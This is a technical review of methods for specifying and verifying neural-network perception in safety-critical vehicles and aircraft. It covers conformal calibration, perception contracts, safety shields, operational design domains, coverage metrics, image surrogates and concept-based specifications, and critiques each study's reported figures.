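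A guarantee for 95% of runs leaves one run in 20 without a guarantee. Those runs needn't be unsafe, but few people would accept a car on that basis. With seven equal regions, a guarantee for 99.9% of runs would require at least 6,999 calibration runs, while the step-by-step method would need 89,999. A simulator can produce either number of runs, but on a test track, even 6,999 complete runs with accurate measurements of the true state would be a large project.

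### When the controller changes

Geng and colleagues collected their calibration runs with the same controller they later verified. This is a restriction, because engineers often respond to a large error bound by changing the controller. If they make the racing car slow down before the corner, it will visit different states at different speeds, and the old runs will no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every such update violates the exchangeability assumption. The paper adds a margin to the old bound, large enough to cover the shift the update could cause, and requires the new plan to be safe under the enlarged bound before anyone uses it.

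Scarbro and Mangal avoid part of the problem by measuring error rates separately for each true state. A new controller changes how often the aircraft is far to the left of the centre line, but not how often the network recognises this when it is there. The conformance figures for LaneNet's cells have much the same advantage. They don't depend on how often the car enters a cell, though they depend somewhat on where in the cell it usually is, less so as the cells get smaller. These figures also become invalid if the images themselves change, so Peper and colleagues check a model again in each new environment.

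### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A car in operation has to use its contract in reverse, starting from the percept. Miao and colleagues call the set of all states that could have produced the percept the contract's preimage:

M⁻¹(z) = all states x for which z is in M(x)

Suppose the contract for a following car allows the reported gap to differ from the true gap by up to 3 metres. If the network reports 20 metres, the preimage contains every gap from 17 to 23 metres. A cautious controller would brake as if the gap were 17 metres.

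To identify the riskiest state in general, Miao and colleagues define a risk function, which assigns a number to each state. They leave the controller unchanged but give it the true percept for the riskiest state in the preimage instead of the network's output. They prove in three steps that this is safe.

1. If the network conforms to the contract, the preimage contains the true state, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one.
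2. The controller is safe with perfect perception, so its action keeps the chosen state inside the invariant.
3. Any action that keeps a riskier state inside the invariant also does so for a less risky state, so the true state stays inside as well.

Step 3 is a strong assumption about the risk function. It is plausible when there is a single danger, since braking that is hard enough for a gap of 17 metres is also hard enough for one of 23. It is much less plausible for steering. If fog makes the car's position so uncertain that the preimage stretches from near the left edge of the lane to near the right, steering away from one edge may take the car over the other.

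Two different dangers are also hard to rank with a single number. Miao and colleagues calculate risk from the distance to the lane edge, the distance to a collision and the heading, and use whichever term is largest. In a 4-metre lane, their formula gives a risk of 0.4 to a well-aligned car 1 metre off-centre and 10 metres from a collision. A centred car 3 metres from a collision gets only 0.2, even though some speeds would be safe for the first car but not for the second. Miao and colleagues chose the formula's weights by trial and error to satisfy the assumption, but did not prove that the weights satisfy it.

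The correction was tested in the CARLA simulator, on a car that follows another vehicle using YOLO and LaneNet. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the networks, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but crashed or left its lane in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 and did no harm in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In the 33 runs, the average delay was 2.8% relative to the same runs with perfect perception, which suggests that the car wasn't simply driving very slowly.

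In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes missing from the preimage, which breaks step 1. Miao and colleagues had estimated the preimage with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, rather than computing it from a verified contract. They trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of percepts and true states from three hours of driving. Running it repeatedly on the same percept gives a collection of possible states, which included the true state 91.2% of the time on test data.

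The failures depended heavily on the controller, so missing states are probably not the whole explanation. The correction prevented failure in all 15 foggy or rainy scenarios with one steering controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the networks and the learned preimage were the same for all three. If the true state is missing in about 9% of cases, it was presumably missing at times in some of the successful runs too. Some controllers seem to recover from a missing state better than others.

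### Permitting only actions that are safe in every possible state

A shield avoids the need to rank states by risk. It is a filter between the controller and the machine that blocks unsafe actions. If perception were perfect, the shield could look up the true state in a table of safe actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to a network that makes mistakes, using conformal prediction to turn the network's single estimate of the state into a set of possible states that includes the true one with, for example, 95% probability. The shield then permits an action only if the table lists it as safe for every state in the set.

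If an aircraft on a taxiway could be either to the left of the line and pointing left, or to the right of it and pointing right, there may be no action that is safe in both cases. The riskiest-state rule would choose one case and steer accordingly. The conformal shield would block every action, leaving the aircraft what Scarbro and colleagues call "stuck". They suggest it could take another picture, stop or call a human operator. Stopping is reasonable on a taxiway, but an aircraft about to touch down cannot stop.

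The shield was tested on a simulated wheeled robot standing in for the taxiing aircraft. At 95% confidence, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's single output. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets of possible states grew, and the robot failed less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

The 95% figure doesn't carry over to the moving robot. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits the positions its permitted actions lead to. Any change of controller causes the same problem. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration data with the shield in place and repeating this several times, but they leave the procedure and a proof for the closed loop to future work.

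Scarbro and Mangal later compared the conformal shield with shields that remember earlier percepts. Memory helps because an aircraft that was on the centre line a moment ago can't be at the edge of the taxiway now, even if the latest image is ambiguous. Their most cautious shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state. Suppose that there are two possible states, the first with a probability between 40% and 60%. The network then gives an answer that it gives 70–90% of the time in the first state and 20–40% of the time in the second. In the worst case, the new probability of the first state is

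(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and in the best case it is 87%. The shield uses the worst case. An action that is safe only in the first state is therefore permitted if the required probability is 50%, and blocked if it is 60%.

In 200 simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps with the conformal shield at its safest setting, 12.5% failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. For the cautious shield with memory, also at its safest setting, the figures were 32%, 46% and 22%. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose the settings that finished the most runs, the conformal shield finished 25%, and nearly all the other runs failed. A simpler shield, which remembers earlier percepts but treats the measured error rates as exact, finished 38%. None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft. With a network this inaccurate, a shield mostly reduces failures by causing more runs to get stuck.

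The cautious shield has a safety proof for the closed loop, which holds if the true error rates lie inside their measured intervals. If each permitted action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action always keeps the aircraft in the safe states, a run of H steps stays safe with probability at least βᴴ. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this guaranteed minimum is 36%. In the matching experiment, 66% of runs had no failure. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a β of 0.9995, but the aircraft already got stuck more often when Scarbro and Mangal raised β from 0.85 to 0.90, and more often again when they raised it to 0.95.

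## Stating the conditions under which the requirement holds

A vision model meets an error tolerance only under certain conditions. TaxiNet, for example, meets a requirement of 90% accuracy for headings on bright images but falls far short of it on dark ones, so a specification has to state its conditions. These must also be short and readable, because nobody can check a system against a vague or endless list.

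### Conditions as parameter ranges

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers usually write it as a list of parameters with permitted values. An ODD for the lane-keeping car might look like this.

| Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Sun altitude | 5° to 90° |
| Rain | none to 2 mm per hour |
| Visibility | at least 500 m |
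| Number of lanes | two, four or six |
| Lane markings | at least 80% of the painted length visible |

Most of these conditions are environment parameters, the e in the closed-loop equation. Testers have to measure each one when they collect images, and the car or its driver must be able to check it on the road. A condition such as "good weather" would be too vague to measure or check.

Even a short list of ten parameters with five levels each gives 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Showing 99.9% conformance takes at least 2,995 images, so showing it separately for each combination would take about 29 billion. Testing one parameter at a time would take far fewer, but it would miss problems that need two conditions at once, such as a low sun reflected in a wet road.

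### What EASA asks for

In its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, the European aviation regulator EASA requires applicants to define an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the component that contains the learned model. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), applicants must also state how complete and representative their data need to be, show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD, and confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD. EASA sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

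EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled data, such as most vision networks, only in components below the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft equipment. A network whose failure alone could cause a crash would presumably not qualify yet.

The concept paper is guidance, and formal rules are still at the proposal stage. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this proposal as the first step of a rulemaking task. In a September 2026 document for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed the third issue of the concept paper as "proposed".

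### Matching the expected mix of conditions

To check whether data are representative, engineers need a target distribution for each parameter. Stefani and colleagues take it from real-world data if they exist, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgement, in that order. They then measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all levels i

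Here pᵢ is the target share of level i and qᵢ its share in the data. D is zero if the two distributions match. If the aircraft will fly 70% of the time by day, 20% at dusk and 10% at night, but the test images are 90% day, 8% dusk and 2% night, D is about 0.17. As engineering guidance, Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.15 to 0.30 as a reason to collect more images of the underrepresented conditions, and values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

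EASA's guidance names the chi-squared test as one possible method, but Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large data sets. For a given mismatch, the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of samples, so even a trivial mismatch fails if the data set is large enough. If the target is half day and half night and the data contain 50.2% day, a set of 10,000 images passes at the usual 5% level, but a set of a million fails.

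Their comparison treats each parameter separately. A data set may contain the right share of night images and the right share of rain images without including any images of rainy nights.

### Covering the combinations

According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance, which means that each level of a parameter appears in at least one test with each level of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and if each parameter has five levels, there are 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers 45 of these, one for each pair of parameters, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. But those tests may miss combinations of three levels, such as a low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings.

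A stricter method requires at least one test in every relevant combination of parameter ranges. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow. They then use physical relations between the parameters to exclude irrelevant combinations, divide each remaining range into bins, and count how many combinations of bins contain a test.

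One example is VerticalCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It takes five numbers as input instead of an image, so it is an easier case than a camera-based system.

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
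| Time to closest approach | 0–60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Two constraints reduce the 192,000 combinations to 76,416. The first excludes altitude gaps that the aircraft could not close in time. With 10 seconds left, the aircraft can climb or descend 533 feet, and a gap of up to 100 feet counts as a near miss, so the constraint excludes gaps above 633 feet. The second excludes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

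The team applied the method to 1.97 million records from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The same records had covered 6,455 combinations before the constraints removed more than two-thirds of them. The method also lists every missing combination, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues argue that the constraints discard nothing relevant to safety. Their argument is convincing for the altitude constraint as long as the other aircraft flies level. It is more doubtful for the second constraint, because wrong advice could bring two aircraft back together, and tests are supposed to find wrong advice. The largest cut, from 55 million to 192,000, comes from fixing two parameters. The coverage figure therefore doesn't apply when the other aircraft climbs or descends.

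A combination counts as covered after a single test, even if the system fails it, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. One test per combination is even weaker evidence for a camera-based system, since two images of a wet road under the same sun can differ in many other ways.

### Searching for weak spots

Engineers can also search the data they already have for conditions in which the network does badly, but most images have no labels for rain, clothing or light. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni and colleagues let experts choose the dimensions, for example from the ODD, and use a general-purpose vision model to label each image along them. They then search combinations of labels for groups of images on which the tested network performs poorly. Because people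 chose the dimensions, they can understand each group as a specific weakness, such as poor performance on pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk.

The labels contain mistakes, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 5% of all others. If a fifth of the images labelled "dark clothing" show something else, the miss rate for that label appears to be only 25%. The method therefore accounts for noisy labels, but it still can't find a weakness along a dimension missing from the list.

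### Verifying one condition at a time

Once engineers know that a network behaves differently in different conditions, they can verify it in each condition separately and combine the results. Watson and colleagues define a scenario as one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps of taxiing in bright light. For each scenario, they compute the chance of failure from every starting state and the chance of reaching each end state without failing. The chance of failure over two consecutive scenarios is the chance of failing in the first, plus the chance of surviving the first and failing in the second from the state where the first ended.

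The table gives the worst-case results for TaxiNet when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight. "Pooled" refers to a single model based on all the images, bright and dark.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

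The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and far too low for one in the dark. An engineer who had only this figure would reject the system, but one who had the separate figures would see that it is worth developing further for use in daylight.

Watson and colleagues also tested a simulated racing car that uses 21 lidar readings. Its chance of failure was 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns, and it never failed on straight track. They suggest that the car might be acceptable on clockwise circuits but not on anticlockwise ones. This is a very short operational design domain (ODD), although a 6.9% chance of hitting a wall would be too high for a full-size car.

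Often nobody knows in advance in which order the conditions will occur. For this case Watson and colleagues look for a set of acceptable starting distributions such that each scenario fails with probability at most ε and otherwise ends in an acceptable distribution again. The chance of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which limits the chance of failure over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues used an ε of 0.306, which limits the chance of failure over only five scenarios to 84%. They acknowledge that these limits are loose.

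The method assumes that every moment is either bright or dark and that error rates stay constant within each condition. Dusk fits neither condition well. Watson and colleagues plan to extend the method to gradual changes.

### Generating the images

A confusion matrix replaces both the camera and the network. Engineers can instead keep the network and replace only the camera, using a perception surrogate that draws an image from the state x and a few condition variables c. If r is the surrogate, the closed loop becomes

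xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(r(xₜ, c))))

Every function in this loop is now a formula or a network, so verification software can analyse the whole loop. But the surrogate must be detailed enough to resemble the camera and small enough for the software to handle.

Earlier surrogates were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The first network also takes a few random numbers as input, so that it can produce different images of the same state. A verifier can prove that a car is safe for every value of these numbers in a given range, but the numbers have no physical meaning. In a GAN for emergency braking, they are four values between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can tell whether this range includes fog.

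In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the random numbers with physical quantities. Their surrogate for colour images in the braking task has a single condition variable, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. A proof over this range can therefore be used directly in an ODD.

They call the surrogate a world model. It builds an image in these steps:

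1. A linear layer turns the state into a grid of 4 by 4 points with 32 values at each.
2. Three further layers double the resolution each time, up to 32 by 32 pixels.
3. The condition variables rescale and shift each channel of the result, according to (1 + γ(c))·channel + β(c), where γ and β are linear functions of c plus a constant.
4. A last layer turns the channels into colours, and the condition variables rescale and shift these once more.

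The state thus controls the scene's geometry, while the conditions control its appearance. The design applies the same rescaling across the whole image, so it probably suits changes in brightness or tint better than a shadow that lengthens as the sun sets. It also uses only operations that verification software can bound.

Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour model on images from 150 simulated drives in one town in the CARLA simulator, with a new sun altitude for each drive. The model has 28,591 parameters, and training took about half a minute. They compared the surrogates' images with images from drives left out of the training data. The pixel error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

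| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Smaller GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
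| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison on the braking images somewhat favours the world models. The colour model received the true sun altitude for each image, while the GANs, which have no such input, used the middle of their random range. The GANs' training images are also unpublished and may have looked different from the test images. In the taxiing task, where all the surrogates learned from the same set of images, the world model's advantage is smaller but clear.

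Even the better surrogate has a pixel error of 0.118, or about 30 of the 255 steps of brightness. The robustness proofs for small vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition allowed changes of one step, so proofs of that kind cannot cover the difference between a surrogate's image and the simulator's.

### Proving that a simulated car stops

The braking task has two state variables, the distance to a stationary obstacle (up to 60 metres) and the car's speed (up to 30 m/s). One network estimates the distance from the image, and another sets how hard the car brakes, updating 20 times a second. Akinwande and colleagues divided the states into 10,000 cells and tried to determine for each cell whether the car always stops in time.

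For each cell, they first simulate thousands of drives, and if any of them crashes, the cell is unsafe. If none does, the software computes a set that contains every state the car could reach from that cell, and splits the cell into smaller ones if this set is too large to be useful. It can also work backwards from a collision to find the set of states that could lead to one. If the two sets do not overlap, the cell is safe. On the greyscale images, this combination settled 3,774 cells, more than any other technique.

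| Images and surrogate | Method | Safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, GAN | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, GAN | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method resolved the whole greyscale version, 38% of which had been open. This result is due to the verification procedure, because the method used the existing GAN and not the world model. The new method also resolved over 80% of the colour version, which had no earlier results at the same control rate. The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and estimated that finishing the analysis would bring total compute to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

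Most of the crashes have little to do with vision. At full braking, the car in this task slows by 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. On these figures, a crash is unavoidable from about 32% of the states, even with perfect perception. The method found crashes in 35% of the cells. Some of the difference comes from cells in which only some of the states make a crash unavoidable.

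The choice of perception network greatly affected how much computation verification took. The published colour task uses an attention network, a type that is hard to bound with verification software, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional one for the main result. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the published size. The attention network was more accurate, with a mean distance error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the convolutional one.

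### From the surrogate to a real camera

These proofs apply to a car that sees the surrogate's images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated images. The colour result covers sun altitudes from horizon to zenith in one simulated town, but not rain, fog or night.

For the proof to carry over, the surrogate would not need to match the camera pixel by pixel. It would be enough if, in every state, the percept from the real image were one that the network could also produce from some image the surrogate can draw. The set of all such percepts is then a summary M(x) like those in perception contracts:

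M(x) = { h(r(x, c)) : c in the permitted range }

Engineers could test conformance to this summary with real images and measured distances. Akinwande and colleagues come close when they compare the network's distance estimates on simulator images with its estimates on the surrogates' images, but they report no rate of conformance. Until someone measures that rate on a real road, the proof is best treated as evidence about the controller and the network under idealised lighting.

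### Checking a model in a new environment

A car will eventually meet conditions that its testers did not sample. Peper and colleagues therefore combine a safety proof for a known environment with a measure of how well the model used in the proof fits a new environment. In their first example, which has no camera, a simulated agent must travel from one corner of a 12-by-12 area to within 2 units of a target at (10, 10), without touching the barriers at the far edges. The agent knows its own position exactly, but its estimate of the target's position contains random errors.

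Peper and colleagues first build a model from data. They divide the area into 576 cells, put the agent in each cell, and record 200 estimates. For every possible estimate in a cell, they compute a confidence interval for its probability. They also calculate which cells the agent could move to after each estimate. If several are possible, the model allows any of them.

The second step is worst-case model checking. PRISM computes the lowest chance that the agent reaches the target safely, across every choice of next cell and every set of probabilities inside the intervals. This was 69% from the starting corner and 84% from (7.5, 7.5), which is much closer to the target.

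The bound holds with 95% confidence only if all the intervals hold simultaneously. The published algorithm adjusts the intervals for the number of possible estimates in a cell but not for the number of cells. With 576 cells at 95% each, the intervals could fail in an average of up to 29 cells. Exact binomial intervals tend to be wider than necessary, so the real number is probably lower.

The third step is a Bayesian check in the new environment. For each cell, Peper and colleagues first treat all probabilities of the estimates as equally plausible, then update this belief with data from the new environment. The cell's confidence is the chance, under the updated belief, that the new probabilities lie inside the old intervals.

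Suppose a cell has only two outcomes, right and wrong, and the model allows the estimate to be right between 80% and 95% of the time. If 45 of 50 new estimates are right, the confidence is about 92%, but if only 30 are right, it is below 0.1%. An ordinary significance test would give only "different" or "no difference found", whereas the confidence rises and falls with the evidence. Peper and colleagues take the median over all cells as the confidence for the whole system.

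In four data sets from the unchanged environment, the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In all ten environments with a shifted target estimate, the median was 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would have separated the two groups.

However, these were easy cases. The shifts ranged from 2.45 to 3 units, more than the radius of the target zone, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to 51% at the smallest shift and 2.5% at the largest. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether the model still applied. Engineers most need help with those smaller shifts, since a network that fails half the time is noticeable without any statistics.

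### How cell size changes the bound

The bound on safety depends heavily on the size of the cells. Peper and colleagues repeated the analysis with four sizes.

| Cell width | Lowest chance of success | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.41 |

Larger cells make the model more pessimistic, because it must allow for the agent being anywhere in a cell after each step. Reducing the cell width from 0.8 to 0.75 raised the bound tenfold, though such a small change in the grid can hardly have made the agent safer. A low bound may therefore reflect only a coarse grid. In the unchanged environment, the agent reached the target in every recorded run.

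The last row also conflicts with the paper's main results, which give bounds between 69% and 84% for ten starting positions at the same cell width and confidence level, far below 99.98%. The median confidence of 0.41 is well below the range of 0.65 to 0.78. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It gives the maximum variance of the estimation error as 0.5 in one place and 4.0 in another, so the two analyses may have used different settings. The direction of the effect is plausible, but an engineer shouldn't rely on the 99.98% figure.

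### The median hides weak cells

Peper and colleagues chose the median over the minimum because some cells have very little new data and therefore low confidence, and these cells would determine the minimum. But up to half of the cells can fail completely without changing the median much. If fog covers only the last stretch before an obstacle, the network may be useless in the few cells where the car has to brake, while the median stays the same.

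The safety bound also requires the model to fit in every cell at once, and even the minimum overstates the confidence that it does. The method updates each cell's belief separately, so the confidences multiply. If 50 cells each had a confidence of 0.78, the confidence that all 50 fit would be about 4 in a million. More data would raise these figures if the environment were unchanged. The median can signal large changes, but it is not the probability that the safety bound still holds. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating the check on the states that matter most in the safety calculation, which would help with both problems.

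They also applied the method to images from the mountain car task, with random noise added to each one. They report a 99.9% chance of reaching the goal from two starting states. In one, the car is already near the top at maximum speed, so it needs only about four more steps. They report no bound for a start in the valley, where the car has to rely on vision for much longer, and no results for images from a changed environment.

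## Writing the requirement in concepts people can name

A steering rule and a lane width determine how large an error in lane position a car can tolerate. A network that sorts photographs into trucks, cars and cats often does not feed a controller, so engineers cannot derive a tolerance in this way. They can limit its error rates, but the network may label trucks correctly only because trucks usually stand on roads, and then fail on a truck in a field. Engineers may therefore want to specify what the network should recognise in a picture before it outputs "truck", and they can do so using concepts, which are visual properties that a person can name, such as "has wheels" or "metallic".

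### A specification language for concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, define a small language for such requirements. It has two kinds of basic statement. One gives the class that the network outputs, and the other compares the strength of two concepts in the image. Engineers can join them with "and", "or" and "not". For example:

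predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > wings

For example, a specification can require that wheels be more strongly present than wings whenever the network outputs "truck". Because this requirement compares two concepts, nobody has to choose a threshold for how strong the evidence of wheels must be.

The comparison still needs a number for each concept, which an ordinary network doesn't provide. The network in this study, ResNet18, turns an image into an embedding of 512 numbers, none of which is labelled with a concept such as "wheels". A final linear layer, the head, turns the embedding into class scores. Mangal and colleagues take the concept labels from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, which maps images and text to vectors in the same space.

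1. For each concept, they write several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's vectors for them. The average, q, gives the direction of the concept.
2. They fit a map z = Mw + d from ResNet18's embedding w to CLIP's space, choosing M and d so that z is as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same image.
3. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and q.

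They tested this on RIVAL-10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes with human labels for 18 visual attributes. A concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall), and each should be stronger than each of the other 12, which gives 72 statements for trucks and 522 across all ten classes.

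Most of these statements, except those about text, held for most of the test photographs of trucks. Mangal and colleagues tried to verify only statements that held for more than 95% of the training images.

### Searching for a counterexample

To verify the example, a solver looks for an embedding that the head labels "truck" but in which wings are stronger than wheels. Both cosines divide by the length of z, so it cancels, and the condition on the concepts becomes

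z·q(wings)/‖q(wings)‖ > z·q(wheels)/‖q(wheels)‖

This is linear in z, and both the map from w to z and the head are linear apart from a constant. The solver therefore only needs to solve a linear program, which takes a few seconds at most, and doesn't need to analyse the rest of ResNet18 or CLIP's image encoder.

The search has to be limited because most sets of 512 numbers don't correspond to any photograph. Mangal and colleagues first limited it to a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value of each number among the images labelled "truck". They then tried a box based only on correctly labelled images, and finally 11 smaller boxes, each for a group of truck images that activate similar neurons.

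The statements held only in small regions. Violations were milder in the second box than in the first, and mildest in the small ones. Two of the small boxes satisfied every statement, but each had shrunk to a single point.

A counterexample is weak evidence against the network, though, because a box can combine the lowest value of one number with the highest value of another even if no photograph does. Mangal and colleagues found that violations often came from such noise.

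### What a pass means when the yardstick is learned

If the solver finds no counterexample, then every embedding in the box that the head labels "truck" is closer, after the map, to CLIP's captions about wheels than to its captions about wings. Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is sound only relative to this learned interpretation, so to conclude anything about real wheels, we have to trust both CLIP and the map. The map is good but not exact. CLIP classified one photograph of a plane correctly, but the mapped ResNet18 embedding of the same photograph was classified as a ship.

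They also suggest that a pass shows the network chose "truck" for the right reasons. This seems too strong, because the statement compares two readings of the embedding, and the head may rely on something else in it, such as the road surface. A pass also doesn't show that the label is correct, and the statement is automatically true of any truck that the network labels "car".

In a follow-up study of the same two models, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) show that the concepts and the label can disagree. They examined the 163 test images that ResNet18 misclassified, 145 of which CLIP classified correctly. For 84 of those 145, the mapped embedding still led CLIP to the correct class, so they attribute the error to ResNet18's head. For the other 61, the embedding itself was misleading.

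Hu and colleagues also tried to detect wrong labels during operation from the pattern of concept comparisons. They report a detection accuracy of about 80% in their introduction, but in their results the method detected 16.3% of misclassified images overall and wrongly flagged 4.9% of correctly classified ones. The detection rates for single classes were 50% to 100%, but they are based on about four misclassified images per class. For horses, the method also flagged 92% of the correct labels.

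Training a model to recognise a condition that nobody can define in terms of pixels is an older idea. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to drive to. They wanted to prove that it never directs the car far left when the road bends right. People labelled images by whether they showed a right bend, and the team trained a small classifier, an "input property characterizer", to reproduce these labels from the values of neurons near the network's output. A solver then searched for neuron values that the classifier classifies as a right bend but that produce a dangerous output.

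Cheng and colleagues proved this property, but couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend. The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every image. If the classifier misses a right bend in a share γ of all images, the property holds only with probability 1 − γ. This probability can overstate how well the proof covers right bends, because γ is a share of all images. If a tenth of images show right bends and the classifier misses one bend in 20, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof doesn't cover 5% of the bends.

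They limited the search to the range of neuron values seen in training, and proposed a monitor that warns when a value leaves this range during driving. The boxes for ResNet18 would need a similar monitor. The method didn't work for some conditions. A classifier they trained to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes did about as well as random guessing, probably because the last layers discard information that isn't needed for the network's output.

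### Building the concepts into the network

Engineers can avoid searching for concepts inside a trained network by using a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the model predicts named concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the class from those concepts alone.

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) use a concept-based model in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Their example is a car that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a Roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing the sign. They describe the 43 classes of a German traffic-sign data set with 43 concepts for colour, border, shape, numbers and symbols. A Roadwork sign, for example, is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol.

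The requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected" then becomes several measurable ones. The model must find the class, and each of the four concepts, in at least a fraction θ of images of Roadwork signs. The safety case doesn't set θ, but we can derive it from a target miss rate. If the system may miss 1% of Roadwork signs, it is enough for the model to miss each concept in at most 0.25% of them, provided that it never adds a false concept and that the right concepts always lead to the right class. The concept requirements don't limit false additions, so an engineer would have to write that limit separately.

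One of the four also adds little. No other sign in the data set has the construction symbol, so requiring a model to find the symbol is almost the same as requiring it to find the class.

Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck averaged 97.34% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network, so it made nearly three times as many errors. The best bottleneck model missed a single Roadwork sign. It found the white colour, the red border and the triangle, which together describe a Yield sign, but not the symbol, so an engineer can see at once which concept it missed.

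Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose rules to apply during operation. A sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. Rules of this kind can detect an impossible sign, but not a mistake that happens to describe a real one. They flag a Priority Road sign for which the model found no colour or shape. They would not flag the missed Roadwork sign, because a white triangle with a red border and no symbol breaks none of the rules. They would also not flag a snow warning that the model took for a blue, round Keep Right sign, with seven concepts wrong.

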